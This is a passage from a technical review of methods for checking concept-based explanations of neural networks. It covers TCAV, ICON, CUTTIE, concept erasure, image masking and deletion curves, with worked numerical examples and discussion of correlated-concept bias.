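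A plausible name doesn't guarantee the right direction either. In the mixed example, with 1 unit of stripes and 0.5 of grass, the activations are 1.5 and 0.5. NMF could split them into 0.5 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, 0). A split into these two directions reproduces the activations exactly for any photograph that contains no more grass than stripes, and the strength of the (1, 0) component is always twice the amount of grass. Anyone who looked at the images where this component is strongest would call it "grass", and a test with labelled photographs would confirm the name.

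Yet this component receives a score of 1, half of the output of 2, and removing it from the activations lowers the output by 1. Removing the grass from the photograph, however, would leave the output at 2, because the strength of the (1, 1) component would rise from 0.5 to 1. A researcher can therefore see the error only by changing the amount of grass in the photograph.

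## Concepts that are correlated or missing from the list

Converting classifier weights into directions works only if a concept's strength is uncorrelated with everything else that varies in the layer. Real data rarely meet this condition. For example, zebras tend to stand on grass, and in a study of brain scans, the participants' sex, income, weight and health are all related. If two concepts are correlated in the data that researchers use to audit a network, the score for one includes part of the other's effect.

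### A small regression

Suppose a network takes brain scans as input, and one of its neurons has an activation of 1 for men and −1 for women. The network's output is twice this activation, so it depends only on sex. We audit the network on equal numbers of men and women, in a sample where sex and standardized income have a correlation of 0.6.

If we regress the activation on income alone, the slope is 0.6, and income appears to explain 36% of the neuron's variance. A linear probe that predicts income from the neuron would also explain 36% of the variance in income. If we regress the activation on both concepts, the slope is 1 for sex and 0 for income. More generally, if the activation is β_s × sex + β_m × income, the regression on income alone gives a slope of β_m + 0.6β_s. Statisticians call the 0.6β_s term omitted-variable bias.

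The same bias affects the concept score. If we compute the direction for income from the covariance between the neuron and the income labels, we also get the slope of 0.6. For a man whose income is one standard deviation above the mean, income's part of the activation is 0.6, so the score attributes 1.2 of the output of 2 to income, whose true effect is 0. For the same network, the score would be 1.8 if the correlation in the audit data were 0.9, and 0 if sex and income were uncorrelated.

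*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder et al., 2019) demonstrates this error in a real network. The network was trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in images where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. It did not use colour, since flipping a bar's colour did not change its prediction. TCAV nevertheless gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible. When colour and orientation were unrelated in the data, TCAV gave colour no importance. A score of 1.0 doesn't imply a large effect, because TCAV measures how often the class score rises, not by how much. But anyone who read the score as importance would conclude that the network relied on colour.

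Comparing concept vectors can reveal correlated concepts. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) computes the average cosine similarity between the vectors of each pair of concepts. In its artificial images, an association between vectors gave "red" a misleadingly high TCAV score for a class of striped triangles. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from Erogullari and colleagues' work on photographs of celebrities. Beards and neckties occurred almost only in pictures of men, so their vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, and steering an image generator towards "necktie" also added facial hair.

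### Concepts that nobody listed

A joint regression separates sex from income only if the researcher has labels for both. If sex is not on the list, income is still credited with 36% of the neuron's variance, and the other 64% remains unexplained. A rule that makes each neuron's shares add up to 1 would assign this 64% to income too, just as "stripes" received the whole logit when "grass" was not on the list.

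A short list of concepts can be misleading even if every concept on it has a good classifier. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes a case in which several listed concepts are mildly related to the prediction, but the one that matters most is missing. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) notes that when people supply the concepts, it is unclear how to identify missing ones. There may also be several minimal lists, because the concepts overlap.

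Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define the completeness of a list of concepts as how well one can recover the network's prediction from the concept scores alone. Random guessing gives a completeness of 0 and a sufficient list gives 1. For instance, if the network makes two predictions equally often, a list that recovers the prediction 80% of the time has a completeness of (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Their method ConceptSHAP uses Shapley values to divide the completeness among the concepts. The model completeness error of Kůr and colleagues measures the same property by the error in the output.

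Completeness can show that a list is too short, but not that its concepts have the right names. In the regression example, a concept score for "income" that we compute from the activations is a multiple of the neuron's activation, so it predicts the output perfectly. A list containing only "income" would have a completeness of 1, although the network doesn't use income.

### ICON: dividing a layer's variance among concepts

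Rane and colleagues' method, ICON, considers all the listed concepts together and reports what they leave unexplained. It does not perturb neurons or train a classifier for each concept. Instead, it divides the variance of a layer's activations:

1. Collect the concept labels for a few hundred inputs or more, and add the outcome that the network was trained to predict. Scale every label and every neuron to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
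2. Find the weighted sum of neurons and the weighted sum of concepts that have the highest covariance with each other. Subtract what each sum accounts for and repeat, until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance. Statisticians call this partial least squares.
3. Within each pair, rank the concepts by their squared weights. Regress the sum of neurons on the highest-ranked concept, then add the others one at a time. Each concept receives only the variance it explains beyond those ranked above it.
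4. Add up each concept's variance over all the pairs and divide by the variance of the whole layer.

The shares and the unexplained remainder σ² then add up to 1:

Σ_k Imp(c_k) + σ² = 1.

The list includes the outcome because it can stand in for real signs of disease that nobody has labelled. If a concept is merely correlated with the disease and ranks below the outcome, the method attributes the variance they share to the outcome.

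The order in step 3 matters whenever concepts are correlated. The table compares four rules for the neuron that follows only sex and for another that is the sum of sex and income, with the same correlation of 0.6. Each number is a share of the neuron's variance.

| Rule | Sex-only neuron: sex | Sex-only neuron: income | Sum neuron: sex | Sum neuron: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each concept alone (marginal R²) | 1 | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
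| Each concept added last (partial R²) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Strongest concept first (ICON) | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

For the neuron that follows only sex, ICON's rule gives the right answer, while the Shapley rule wrongly gives income 0.18. For the neuron that follows the sum of the two concepts, which matter equally, the Shapley rule is right. ICON gives one concept 0.8, four times as much as the other, and a tiny change in the data could switch which concept gets the larger value. Rane and colleagues chose ICON's rule because it reduces false alarms when researchers screen for shortcuts. The slopes of a joint regression would distinguish the two neurons, but they become unstable when many concepts are strongly correlated.

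ICON also controls only for concepts on the list. If sex were missing, the large unexplained share would be a useful warning, but ICON would still wrongly assign 0.36 to income.

### ICON's simulation

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on artificial images of coloured shapes, for which they knew how each concept affected the picture. They trained 90 networks, covering six causal scenarios, five layer widths and three random starts. Of the 100 candidate concepts, 15 influenced the images. The other 85 had a true importance of zero, but 60 of them were correlated with one of the 15. They gave each method 30 of the concepts and 500 images.

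A concept's true importance was the share of a layer's variance that came from changing that concept. The researchers scaled each set of scores to add up to 1, then measured a method's error as half the sum of the absolute differences between its scores and the true ones. An error of 0.34 means that about a third of the total importance is assigned to the wrong concepts.

Two layers below the logit, ICON's error was 0.34, compared with 0.52 for the best of seven baselines. One layer below, the errors were 0.22 and 0.39. At the logit, partial R² did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.15.

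When a concept with a true importance of zero had a correlation of 0.6 with a truly important concept, linear probes gave it 8 to 12 times as much importance as when the correlation was 0. With ICON, the ratio was 1.0 to 1.2. Partial R² showed no such increase, but it needed about 5,000 images to match the accuracy that ICON reached with about 250 one layer below the logit. ICON's advantage with small samples matters in medicine, where researchers often have concept labels for only a few hundred patients.

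The simulation suits ICON in two ways. First, the concepts that influenced the images were independent of one another, so when two listed concepts shared variance, at most one of them had influenced the images. ICON gives shared variance to the strongest contributor, which is right in that case, but the simulation did not test the harder case in which a network uses two correlated concepts. Second, the true importance was a share of variance, as ICON's scores are, whereas scores from probes and concept vectors are on other scales. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in scale explains part of those methods' errors.

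Variance in a hidden layer can also come from concepts that the network doesn't use for its prediction. Concepts that were visible in the images but irrelevant to the prediction made up 72% to 84% of the true importance two layers below the logit, but 1% to 2% at the logit. Even a method that perfectly recovered the true scores at the earlier layer would therefore mostly describe information that the network later discards.

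### An artefact the model never saw

In a second experiment, Rane and colleagues trained VGG-16 networks to recognise skin cancer and inserted a microscope-lens artefact into some of the images. One network never saw the artefact during training. They audited this network on nine sets of images in which 10% to 90% of the melanomas had the artefact, so the artefact's correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94.

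ICON always assigned the artefact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. The linear probe's figure rose with the correlation and reached 12%, while the scores from two kinds of concept vector fluctuated but stayed high. ICON also assigned less than 1% to an inserted timestamp that never appeared in training, even when the timestamp was strongly correlated with an artefact that the network used.

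A method that always reported zero would pass both tests, so the researchers also trained networks on data with the artefact in up to 90% of the melanomas. ICON's estimate for the logits rose from about 0% to 43% as that share increased. ICON found the artefact in the early layers of both clean and affected networks, but it persisted up to the logits only in the affected ones.

These percentages are shares of the variance that the listed concepts and outcomes explained. At least about 80% of the variance in the hidden layers remained unexplained. At the logits, about 55% remained unexplained for the clean network and 42% for one trained with the artefact in 40% of melanomas. The researchers also assumed that an artefact absent from training has no importance. This is plausible but not certain, because a lens border darkens part of the image and could change the output of a network that never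 learned to use it.

A network that used brain scans to distinguish binge drinkers from other people was right 60.0% of the time. ICON attributed about 40% of the variance in the network's final score to sex, more than to any other concept. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex was unrelated to drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance. This agrees with ICON's result and is good evidence that the original accuracy depended largely on sex.

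In a network that predicted people's age, ICON attributed about 77% of the output's variance to age, under 1% to a few other concepts together, and left about 22% unexplained. The researchers then tested whether each of eight other concepts was related to the prediction after controlling for age and the other seven. They found a relation for only the three concepts that ICON ranked highest after age. Employment status, which a linear probe ranked highest after age, did not pass the test. ICON had attributed only 0.1% to 0.4% of the variance to each of the three concepts, so the test supports its ranking of very small effects more than its estimate of their size.

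ICON assumes that the layer encodes concepts linearly. If a network responds to unusually high or low brightness but not to average brightness, a straight line may explain none of that response. The response would then fall into the unexplained share, and the researcher couldn't distinguish it from the effect of a missing concept. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend supplying every available label, following each concept through several layers and checking the findings with targeted tests.

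### Testing many neurons

ICON estimates how much of a layer each concept accounts for, but it doesn't identify the neurons responsible. Testing neurons individually creates a multiple-testing problem. If a layer has 512 neurons and none is related to the outcome, tests at the usual 5% level will still flag about 26.

The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate, the chance of making even one false finding. It divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 512 neurons is tested at about 0.01%. A more lenient remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of findings that are false. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) controls this rate when testing whether clusters of neurons matter more than random groups. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no larger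 than its rank times 0.05/m, and counts the tests up to that point as findings.

Correlated neurons cause a second problem. To avoid crediting a neuron with a signal it only shares with another, we can test whether it carries information that the rest of the layer doesn't. But if two neurons carry the same signal, neither adds information to the other, so both fail the test. If their correlation is 0.9, each predicts 81% of the other's variance, and the test can use only the remaining 19%. It then needs roughly five times as many inputs as it would for an independent neuron. If the correlation is 1, no number of inputs is enough.

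Testing both neurons together solves this, because the rest of the layer no longer includes a copy of their signal. Mandozzi and Bühlmann (2013), in *Hierarchical Testing in the High-Dimensional Setting with Correlated Variables*, developed this idea for linear regression, building on Meinshausen (2008). They arrange the variables in a tree of clusters, test the largest cluster first, and test smaller clusters only within those that show an effect. The data therefore determine how precisely the method can locate the signal. We may identify a group without being able to tell which of its members matter, a limitation noted in *A sequential rejection testing method for high-dimensional regression with correlated variables* (2015).

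### CUTTIE: testing clusters of neurons

*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) applies the tree to the neurons of a trained network. Its method, CUTTIE, works on one layer at a time:

1. Give each neuron a score on every input. The score is either its activation or its relevance to each class from Concept Relevance Propagation.
2. On one set of inputs, build a tree in which neurons with strongly correlated scores share a cluster. The whole layer is at the top and single neurons are at the bottom.
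3. On a separate set, test whether the top cluster carries information about the target, which is the measured outcome and not the network's prediction. If it does, test the two clusters below it, and continue down every branch that passes.
4. For each smaller cluster, use the scores of all neurons outside it to predict both the target and the cluster's own scores. The cluster passes if the errors of these two predictions are correlated strongly enough.

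A cluster of |C| neurons in a layer of M neurons must be significant at the level 0.05 × |C|/M, so the threshold is stricter for smaller clusters. In a layer of 32 neurons, it is 5% for the whole layer, 0.31% for a pair and 0.16% for a single neuron.

This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%. CUTTIE can only reach an uninformative cluster by passing every cluster above it, so the first false finding on any branch is the highest uninformative cluster on that branch. Because these highest clusters don't overlap, their sizes add up to at most M and their error levels to at most 5%. The argument requires valid p-values and a tree built without the test data.

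The researchers checked the method on random DNA sequences with 32 inserted patterns. They built a small network by hand, with one neuron to detect each pattern, and divided the neurons into four groups of eight:

| Group | Pattern affects the target | Network uses the neuron | Found with activations | Found with relevances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and used | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Real but unused | Yes | No | Yes | No |
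| Shortcut | No | Yes | No | No |
| Neither | No | No | No | No |

CUTTIE kept the rate of false findings close to 5% in every version of the simulation. In the basic version, it found nearly all the informative clusters when given at least 2,000 sequences, half of which it used to build the tree. Choosing the neurons with the highest average relevance almost always included a wrong one, because the shortcuts had relevance too.

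In an experiment where pairs of neurons had a correlation of 0.9, CUTTIE identified almost every pair that contained a signal, even with 200 sequences. Testing each neuron individually, given the rest of the layer, required at least 2,000 sequences to do this. CUTTIE was no better at identifying which neuron in a pair mattered, because it tests single neurons at the same strict level.

Another version shows that a missing variable can mislead this method as well. Four shortcut patterns tended to occur together with four patterns that affected the target but that the network ignored. The neurons for the ignored patterns had zero relevance, so CUTTIE removed them before testing relevances. With enough data, it then selected the four shortcuts, because their relevances were the best available evidence of the missing patterns. The paper counts these as correct findings because the shortcuts carry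 information that the remaining neurons do not, even though the shortcut patterns did not affect the target.

### A genomics model

The researchers also applied CUTTIE to a network that predicts how accessible stretches of DNA are in 12 cell types of zebrafish embryos. Accessibility affects which genes a cell can switch on. CUTTIE used relevances to select 112 of the 352 neurons in five layers as informative about differences between cell types. The procedure was meant to keep the chance of any false finding across all the layers to at most 2.5%.

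To interpret these neurons, the researchers extracted the DNA patterns through which each one contributed and compared them with a database of patterns that known proteins bind to. Several first-layer neurons matched proteins with known roles in the right cell type, such as GATA2 in endoderm and TP73 in epidermal cells. The matches are encouraging because the network had no access to the database during training. However, the paper does not report the same comparison for the 240 neurons that CUTTIE did not select, so it is unclear whether selected neurons were more likely to match.

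The 2.5% guarantee is also less secure than in the simulation, because it assumes test data independent of the network. The researchers held the test chromosomes out of training but used them to choose the network's final version. They also tested only the 1,500 most specific stretches of DNA for each cell type, so the findings may not apply to ordinary stretches.

### What each method holds constant

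When ICON estimates a concept's importance, it holds the higher-ranked concepts on the list constant. CUTTIE holds the other neurons constant instead, and its tests need no concept labels. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) combines elements of both by testing whether the network's predictions depend on a concept, given the other concepts. All three can wrongly identify a correlate as the cause if they don't hold the real cause constant.

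| | ICON | CUTTIE with activations | CUTTIE with relevances |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it explains | Variance in a layer | The measured target | The measured target |
| What it holds constant | Listed concepts and the outcome, in order of strength | Activations of the other neurons | Relevances of the other neurons for the same class |
| What a positive result means | The layer varies with the concept | The cluster has information about the target that the rest of the layer lacks | The network uses the cluster, and its relevance is informative about the target |
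| What it says about use | Little in hidden layers, more at the logit | Nothing | The network uses the neurons, but their concept may not affect the target |

The two methods can produce opposite results for a shortcut. Suppose a network relies on sex to predict a disease, and we test it at a hospital where sex and the disease are unrelated. The logit still varies with sex, so ICON would give sex a large share. The neurons for sex carry no information about who is ill there, so CUTTIE should not select them, even with relevances. A researcher would therefore use ICON to look for shortcuts and CUTTIE to look for biological signals. CUTTIE may still leave out an informative cluster if the test has too few inputs to detect its signal.

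## Checking a concept score by changing the concept itself

In the zebra example, stripes received 2.95 of the logit's 3.5 points. If we read this score as a prediction, removing only the stripes from the photograph should lower the logit to about 0.55. The example of the two mixed neurons showed that such a prediction can fail even when every neuron's relevance is correct.

Researchers can test the prediction by changing the concept in the input or in a layer's activations. Editing the input is closer to the experiment we want, but it is hard to change only the concept. Activations are easy to change for any input, but we have to know which change corresponds to the concept.

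### Small steps along a concept vector

TCAV makes the smallest possible change. Let v be a concept activation vector (CAV) from a linear concept classifier, and let g_k be the part of the network that turns the layer's activations a into the logit of class k. The sensitivity of an input x is

S(x) = ∇g_k(a) · v,

the rate at which the logit rises as the activations move along v. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs with a positive sensitivity:

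TCAV = (inputs of class k with S(x) > 0) / (all inputs of class k).

A score near 1 means that a small step towards the concept nearly always raises the logit, and a score near 0.5 means that the step has no consistent effect. The size of the effect doesn't enter the score, as these sensitivities for five photographs of zebras show:

| Concept | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Photo 5 | TCAV | Mean |
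|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −3 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Grass | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 | −1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Dust | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stripes score higher than grass, although a step towards stripes lowers the logit on average. Dust has no effect, but it gets the same score as a concept that lowers the logit on every photograph. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) points out this second problem. It would arise in the brightness example, where the correct direction for stripes gives a sensitivity of exactly zero everywhere. The TCAV score would be 0, and a reader would conclude that stripes count against the class.

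Reporting the mean instead makes the score depend on the length of v, since doubling that length doubles every sensitivity. Means are therefore comparable between concepts only if the vectors are scaled the same way, for example to match the change in activations when a concept goes from absent to present.

### Scores that change from run to run

Researchers usually draw the negative examples for a CAV at random, and each new draw gives a different vector. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied this variation by keeping the concept examples fixed and letting the number of random examples, N, grow. They proved that √N(β_N − β_∞) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero, where β_N is the vector from N random examples and β_∞ is its limit as N grows. The variance of the vector therefore falls as 1/N. The proof assumes that this limit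 exists and that the random examples surround the average concept example in every direction. Experiments with image, text, tabular and image-text models agreed with the 1/N rule.

The sensitivity on any one input follows the same rule because it is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, but the TCAV score often does not. In many of Wenkmann and Garreau's settings, the score's variance fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity is so close to zero that its sign flips with a tiny change in the vector.

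How long this lasts depends on how close the sensitivity is to zero. Suppose the sensitivity on one photograph varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2/√N. If its true value is 0.1, it comes out positive in 69% of runs with 100 random examples and in practically all runs with 10,000. If its true value is exactly 0, it comes out positive in half of the runs for any N. As N grows, the variance therefore vanishes unless some sensitivities are exactly 0. The experiments used at most 300 random examples, so they can't show whether the plateaus would end with more data. With a few hundred examples, the practical problem is the same either way.

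Testing more photographs doesn't necessarily help, because they all share one concept vector and the sensitivities of borderline photographs tend to change sign together. In the extreme case, where the layer feeds the logits directly, the gradient is the same for every photograph. All the sensitivities then have the same sign, so the TCAV score can only be 0 (the concept never helps) or 1 (it always helps). A neutral concept is equally likely to get either score on each run.

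Kim and colleagues' original remedy is to repeat the procedure with separate random sets, average the scores and test whether the average differs from chance. With s independent runs, the variance of the average falls as 1/s. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend several runs with a modest N for a stable score, and a single run with as many examples as possible, using the difference between the two groups' means, for a stable vector.

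Schnoor and colleagues dispute the first recommendation, since splitting a fixed budget of examples makes each vector noisier. Their α-TCAV trains one vector on all the examples and replaces the yes-or-no vote of each input with a graded one. Let τ be the standard deviation that the sensitivity would have if one redrew the examples. The score is the average over the class's inputs of

Φ(κ S(x)/τ),

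where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 0.5, 1 into 0.84 and 3 into 0.999. A very large κ brings back ordinary TCAV. With κ = 1, normally distributed noise and no prior preference for either sign, the value for one input is the probability that its true sensitivity is positive. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the expected score equals that of s averaged runs, and the variance is no larger.

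For one input and s = 5, their model gives these values:

| Score | Variance if the true sensitivity is 0 | Expected score if it is 2τ |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV, one vector | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| TCAV, average over five vectors | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 1/2 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Splitting the budget makes the score of a neutral concept less variable, but it pulls the score of a clearly positive one towards 0.5. In the right-hand case it also raises the variance from 0.022 to 0.030. The graded vote avoids most of this trade-off, but its variance still doesn't fall as 1/N for an exactly neutral concept, because S and τ both shrink as examples accumulate and their ratio stays just as variable. With κ = 1, the value for that input is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the budget.

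Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on ten attributes and ten species in the CUB bird photographs. With κ = 1/2, its score closely matched the five-run average and had the lowest variance of the four scores. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so the benefit is knowing how uncertain a score is.

A more stable score can still measure something other than the intended concept. A reference vector built from all the photographs with and without an attribute partly reflected which species tend to have that attribute. A second reference vector compared photographs only within species, and for some combinations of attribute and class the two vectors produced very different TCAV scores. As the number of examples grew, the random error shrank, but the error of some α-TCAV scores relative to the within-species reference rose a little because noise no longer masked their bias. More examples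 and smoother votes make TCAV a more precise test of the vector, but researchers still have to show that the vector represents the concept.

### Erasing a concept from a layer

A small step shows how the logit would respond to slightly more of a concept. To learn how much a prediction owes to the concept already in the layer, one has to take it out. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues published in 2021, does this for language models:

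1. Train a linear classifier for the concept and scale its weight vector w to length 1.
2. Replace the activations a of every input with a − (w · a)w, so that this classifier gives the same answer for all inputs.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than chance.
4. Run the rest of the network on the remaining activations and measure how its predictions change.
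5. Remove the same number of random directions and compare.

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much removing a concept changed the model's predictions. This is further evidence that a model can encode information without using it.

The procedure can remove too much. In the brightness example, the activations were s + n = 3 and n = 2, and the output was neuron 2. The classifier's weights are proportional to (1, −1), so the first round replaces both activations with their average, 2.5. The output rises from 2 to 2.5, although it doesn't depend on stripes. Both neurons now equal n + s/2, which still tends to be higher on striped photographs, so a second classifier can detect stripes again. Removing that classifier's direction sets both neurons to zero. This also removes the brightness and reduces the output to 0, which makes stripes look essential even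 though the network doesn't use them.

The comparison with random directions would expose the error here, because removing any two directions empties a layer of two neurons. It could miss the error in a layer with hundreds of neurons, where a few random directions may carry little that the network needs while the directions correlated with a concept carry a lot. Kumar and colleagues raised the general objection in 2022 that a concept classifier also relies on features that merely accompany the concept, so removing the directions it uses can destroy those features and still leave part of the concept behind.

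Later methods are designed to remove less. LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) makes the smallest change after which no linear classifier can detect the concept. For a single concept, it measures the concept's strength with the best linear classifier but subtracts it along the concept's direction, the vector of covariances that Haufe and colleagues used to interpret classifier weights. If stripes and brightness are uncorrelated, that direction is (1, 0), so only neuron 1 changes and the output stays at 2, which is correct.

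Correlated concepts remain a problem even with the smallest possible change. Suppose stripes and brightness each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The direction becomes (1.6, 0.6), and erasing one unit of stripes lowers neuron 2, and with it the output, by 0.6. This is the same bias that made income appear to have part of the effect of sex. No linear method can avoid it, because a classifier could use brightness to predict stripes if brightness were left intact. A method therefore cannot both make a concept unreadable and leave its correlates unchanged, and measuring what the concept does requires leaving them unchanged.

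An erasure that changes nothing is also ambiguous. In the square of tigers, zebras, lions and cows, the striped and unstriped animals had the same average activations. Linear erasure would leave that layer unchanged, although later layers could still combine the two neurons to recognise stripes.

### Hiding a concept in the picture

Changing the photograph avoids the need for a vector inside the network. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, automate this for image models. Their method needs only the network's outputs, so it can check a neuron-based score without using the same neurons:

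1. Turn the concept's name into a vector with SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, and find the 50 images in a collection that fit it best.
2. Split each image into patches and select those that match the concept unusually well, more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. This is about 7% of the patches.
3. Fill the selected patches in seven different ways. Keep the version whose change in SigLIP's image vector points most nearly in the concept's direction.
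4. Subtract the network's probability for the class on the filled image from its probability on the original.

SigLIP chooses the fill without access to the network's output, so the procedure doesn't simply pick the fill that does the most damage. It offers seven because each one leaves something behind or adds something new:

| Fill | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|
| Blur | Leaves the region's average colour |
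| Black | Adds a flat patch; changes dark objects little |
| White | Adds a flat patch; changes light objects little |
| Average ImageNet colour | Adds a flat patch in a neutral colour |
| Opposite hue | Leaves edges, texture and shape |
| Random noise | Adds visible static |
| Blurred noise | Adds a smooth patch with no content |

The network may respond to a black rectangle as well as to the missing stripes. Placing a rectangle of the same size over the background can help estimate the rectangle's own effect. If covering the stripes lowers the "zebra" logit by 2 and covering the background lowers it by 0.8, a good part of the first drop may be unrelated to the stripes.

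A mask can also hide more or less than the concept. Covering a smiling mouth hides the lipstick too, and leaves a face without a mouth rather than one with a neutral expression. The cheeks and eyes may still show the smile. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't work for concepts without a location, such as lighting or happiness.

The global score is the average drop in probability divided by the standard deviation of the drops across images. A concept that lowers the probability by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, scores 5, while one that lowers it by 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.25, scores 2. Like TCAV, the global score is higher for consistent effects, so the average drop itself is the better check on a claim about the size of a concept's effect.

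Tokas and colleagues compared their scores with a reference they made by blacking out regions that people or a segmentation model had marked. For a ResNet-18 trained on celebrity faces, the rank correlation with this reference was 0.615, compared with 0.319 for TCAV. On everyday scenes, the correlations were 0.315 and 0.030. This reference comes from masking, unlike the known truth in ICON's simulation, so it shares their method's confounds and is biased towards their method over TCAV.

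They recognised this objection and ran a second test whose reference doesn't rely on masks. They added a coloured block, with one colour per class, to some of the training images and trained a network at each of 11 rates from 0% to 100%. The more a network can rely on the block, the less it should depend on the ordinary concepts. Hide and Seek's average score for those concepts fell as expected, with correlations of 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for scenes, whereas TCAV's average showed no significant relationship. This is a fairer comparison, but it tests only the average over all concepts. A method could pass it and still rank hair above eyeglasses when the network depends more on eyeglasses.

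Masking can also underestimate a concept's importance when the network's inputs are redundant. One network outlines crop fields from two satellite images of the same place, one from the planting season and one from the harvest season. Hiding areas of "complex cultivation" in either image alone had almost no effect, but hiding them in both had a large one. Masking only one image would therefore have given the concept an importance of nearly zero. Tokas and colleagues conclude that the network has learned that such areas look different in the two seasons. A simpler explanation is that either image is sufficient, as with the maximum of two neurons.

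In another application, the researchers hid each of 79 kinds of object in photographs of people and measured how the probabilities of male and female words changed in the captions of ten models. Ties were among the 20 objects that most favoured male words in nine of the models, compared with about a quarter of the models expected by chance. This is unlikely to be luck, but a mask over a tie can also cover part of a man's shirt, so the tie alone may not explain the effect.

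### Pairs that differ in one concept

Cleaner tests use pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept. Researchers can make such pairs when they control how the concept enters the data. For example, Goyal and colleagues flipped the colour of bars, and Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to skin images.

With text, people have to write the pairs. CEBaB, a 2022 benchmark, contains restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change the opinion of one aspect, such as the food or the service. The difference between a model's outputs on the two versions is the effect a concept score should predict.

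Comparing the score with each pair is a stricter test than comparing averages. Suppose the output falls by 2, 1 and 0 on three pairs, and the score predicts a fall of 1 for each. The score matches the average fall exactly, so it is correct as a global score. As a local explanation, it is wrong for two of the three pairs, with an average absolute error of 0.67 per pair.

Rewritten pairs can also be confounded. An editor who changes "the soup was wonderful" to "the soup was cold and late" has changed the service as well as the food. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) also note in *ConSim* that labelled concepts of this kind are hard to define, validate and align with a model's internal representations. Such pairs can test the score only of a named concept, such as "food", and not of one that an algorithm found and nobody has named.

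### Removing concepts in order of importance

For those unnamed concepts, researchers often use a deletion curve. They remove the concepts from a layer one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring one, and plot the network's output. If the scores are good, the output should fall quickly.

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, used this test on image classifiers whose logits are exact sums of concept contributions. They place a sparse autoencoder inside the network and let the layers above work only with its reconstruction. All the network's layers are of a type called B-cos, which has no constant terms and multiplies each weighted sum by a power of the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input. Each logit can then be written as

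Σ_k W_k(u) u_k,

where u_k is the activation of concept k and W_k(u) is a weight that depends on all the activations. The term for concept k is its contribution. The price is a loss of less than 3% in accuracy on ImageNet, and an explanation that applies to the modified network.

Even when concept contributions sum exactly to the output, they may not correctly predict the effect of removing a concept, because removal changes the effective weights of the others. Take a single B-cos unit with weights of 1 and 0 and concept activations of 3 and 4. The weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is their product, 1.8. The contributions are 1.8 and 0. Setting the second activation to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3, an increase of 1.2, even though the second concept's contribution was zero.

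The deletion test is informative even for FaCT. Removing concepts in order of FaCT's contributions lowered both the top logit and the overall accuracy faster than removing them in order of their gradients or Sobol indices, which measure how much the output varies when a concept does. The advantage was largest in earlier layers. In one of these, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues traced this to a small group of concepts that contribute to every decision, which means that much of the steep fall came from disabling the network in general. More convincingly, FaCT's ordering still did better when they protected this group from deletion.

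Part of an advantage like this can come from the choice of replacement value. The zebra example shows how, if we treat each neuron as a concept. Zero ablation ranked neuron 1 first, then neuron 3, then neuron 2, while mean ablation put neuron 3 ahead of neuron 1. Starting from a logit of 3.5, these are the values after each removal:

| Order of removal | Logit when zeros replace the activations | Logit when means replace them |
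|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 (from zero ablation) | 0.5, −1, 0 | 2.75, 1.75, 1.75 |
| 3, 1, 2 (from mean ablation) | 2, −1, 0 | 2.5, 1.75, 1.75 |

Each ranking beats the others when the test uses its own replacement value. FaCT's contributions are zero whenever a concept is inactive, so deleting concepts by setting their activations to zero favors them. A gradient ranking ignores how active a concept is, so many of its early deletions may be of inactive concepts, where setting the activation to zero changes nothing. Repeating the test with other replacement values would show how much of FaCT's lead remains.

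The curve also depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the curve unchanged, so a steep curve can't confirm that stripes account for 2.95 points. To test that number, one has to compare the predicted fall with the measured fall for each concept.

### Checks that leave the network and the inputs alone

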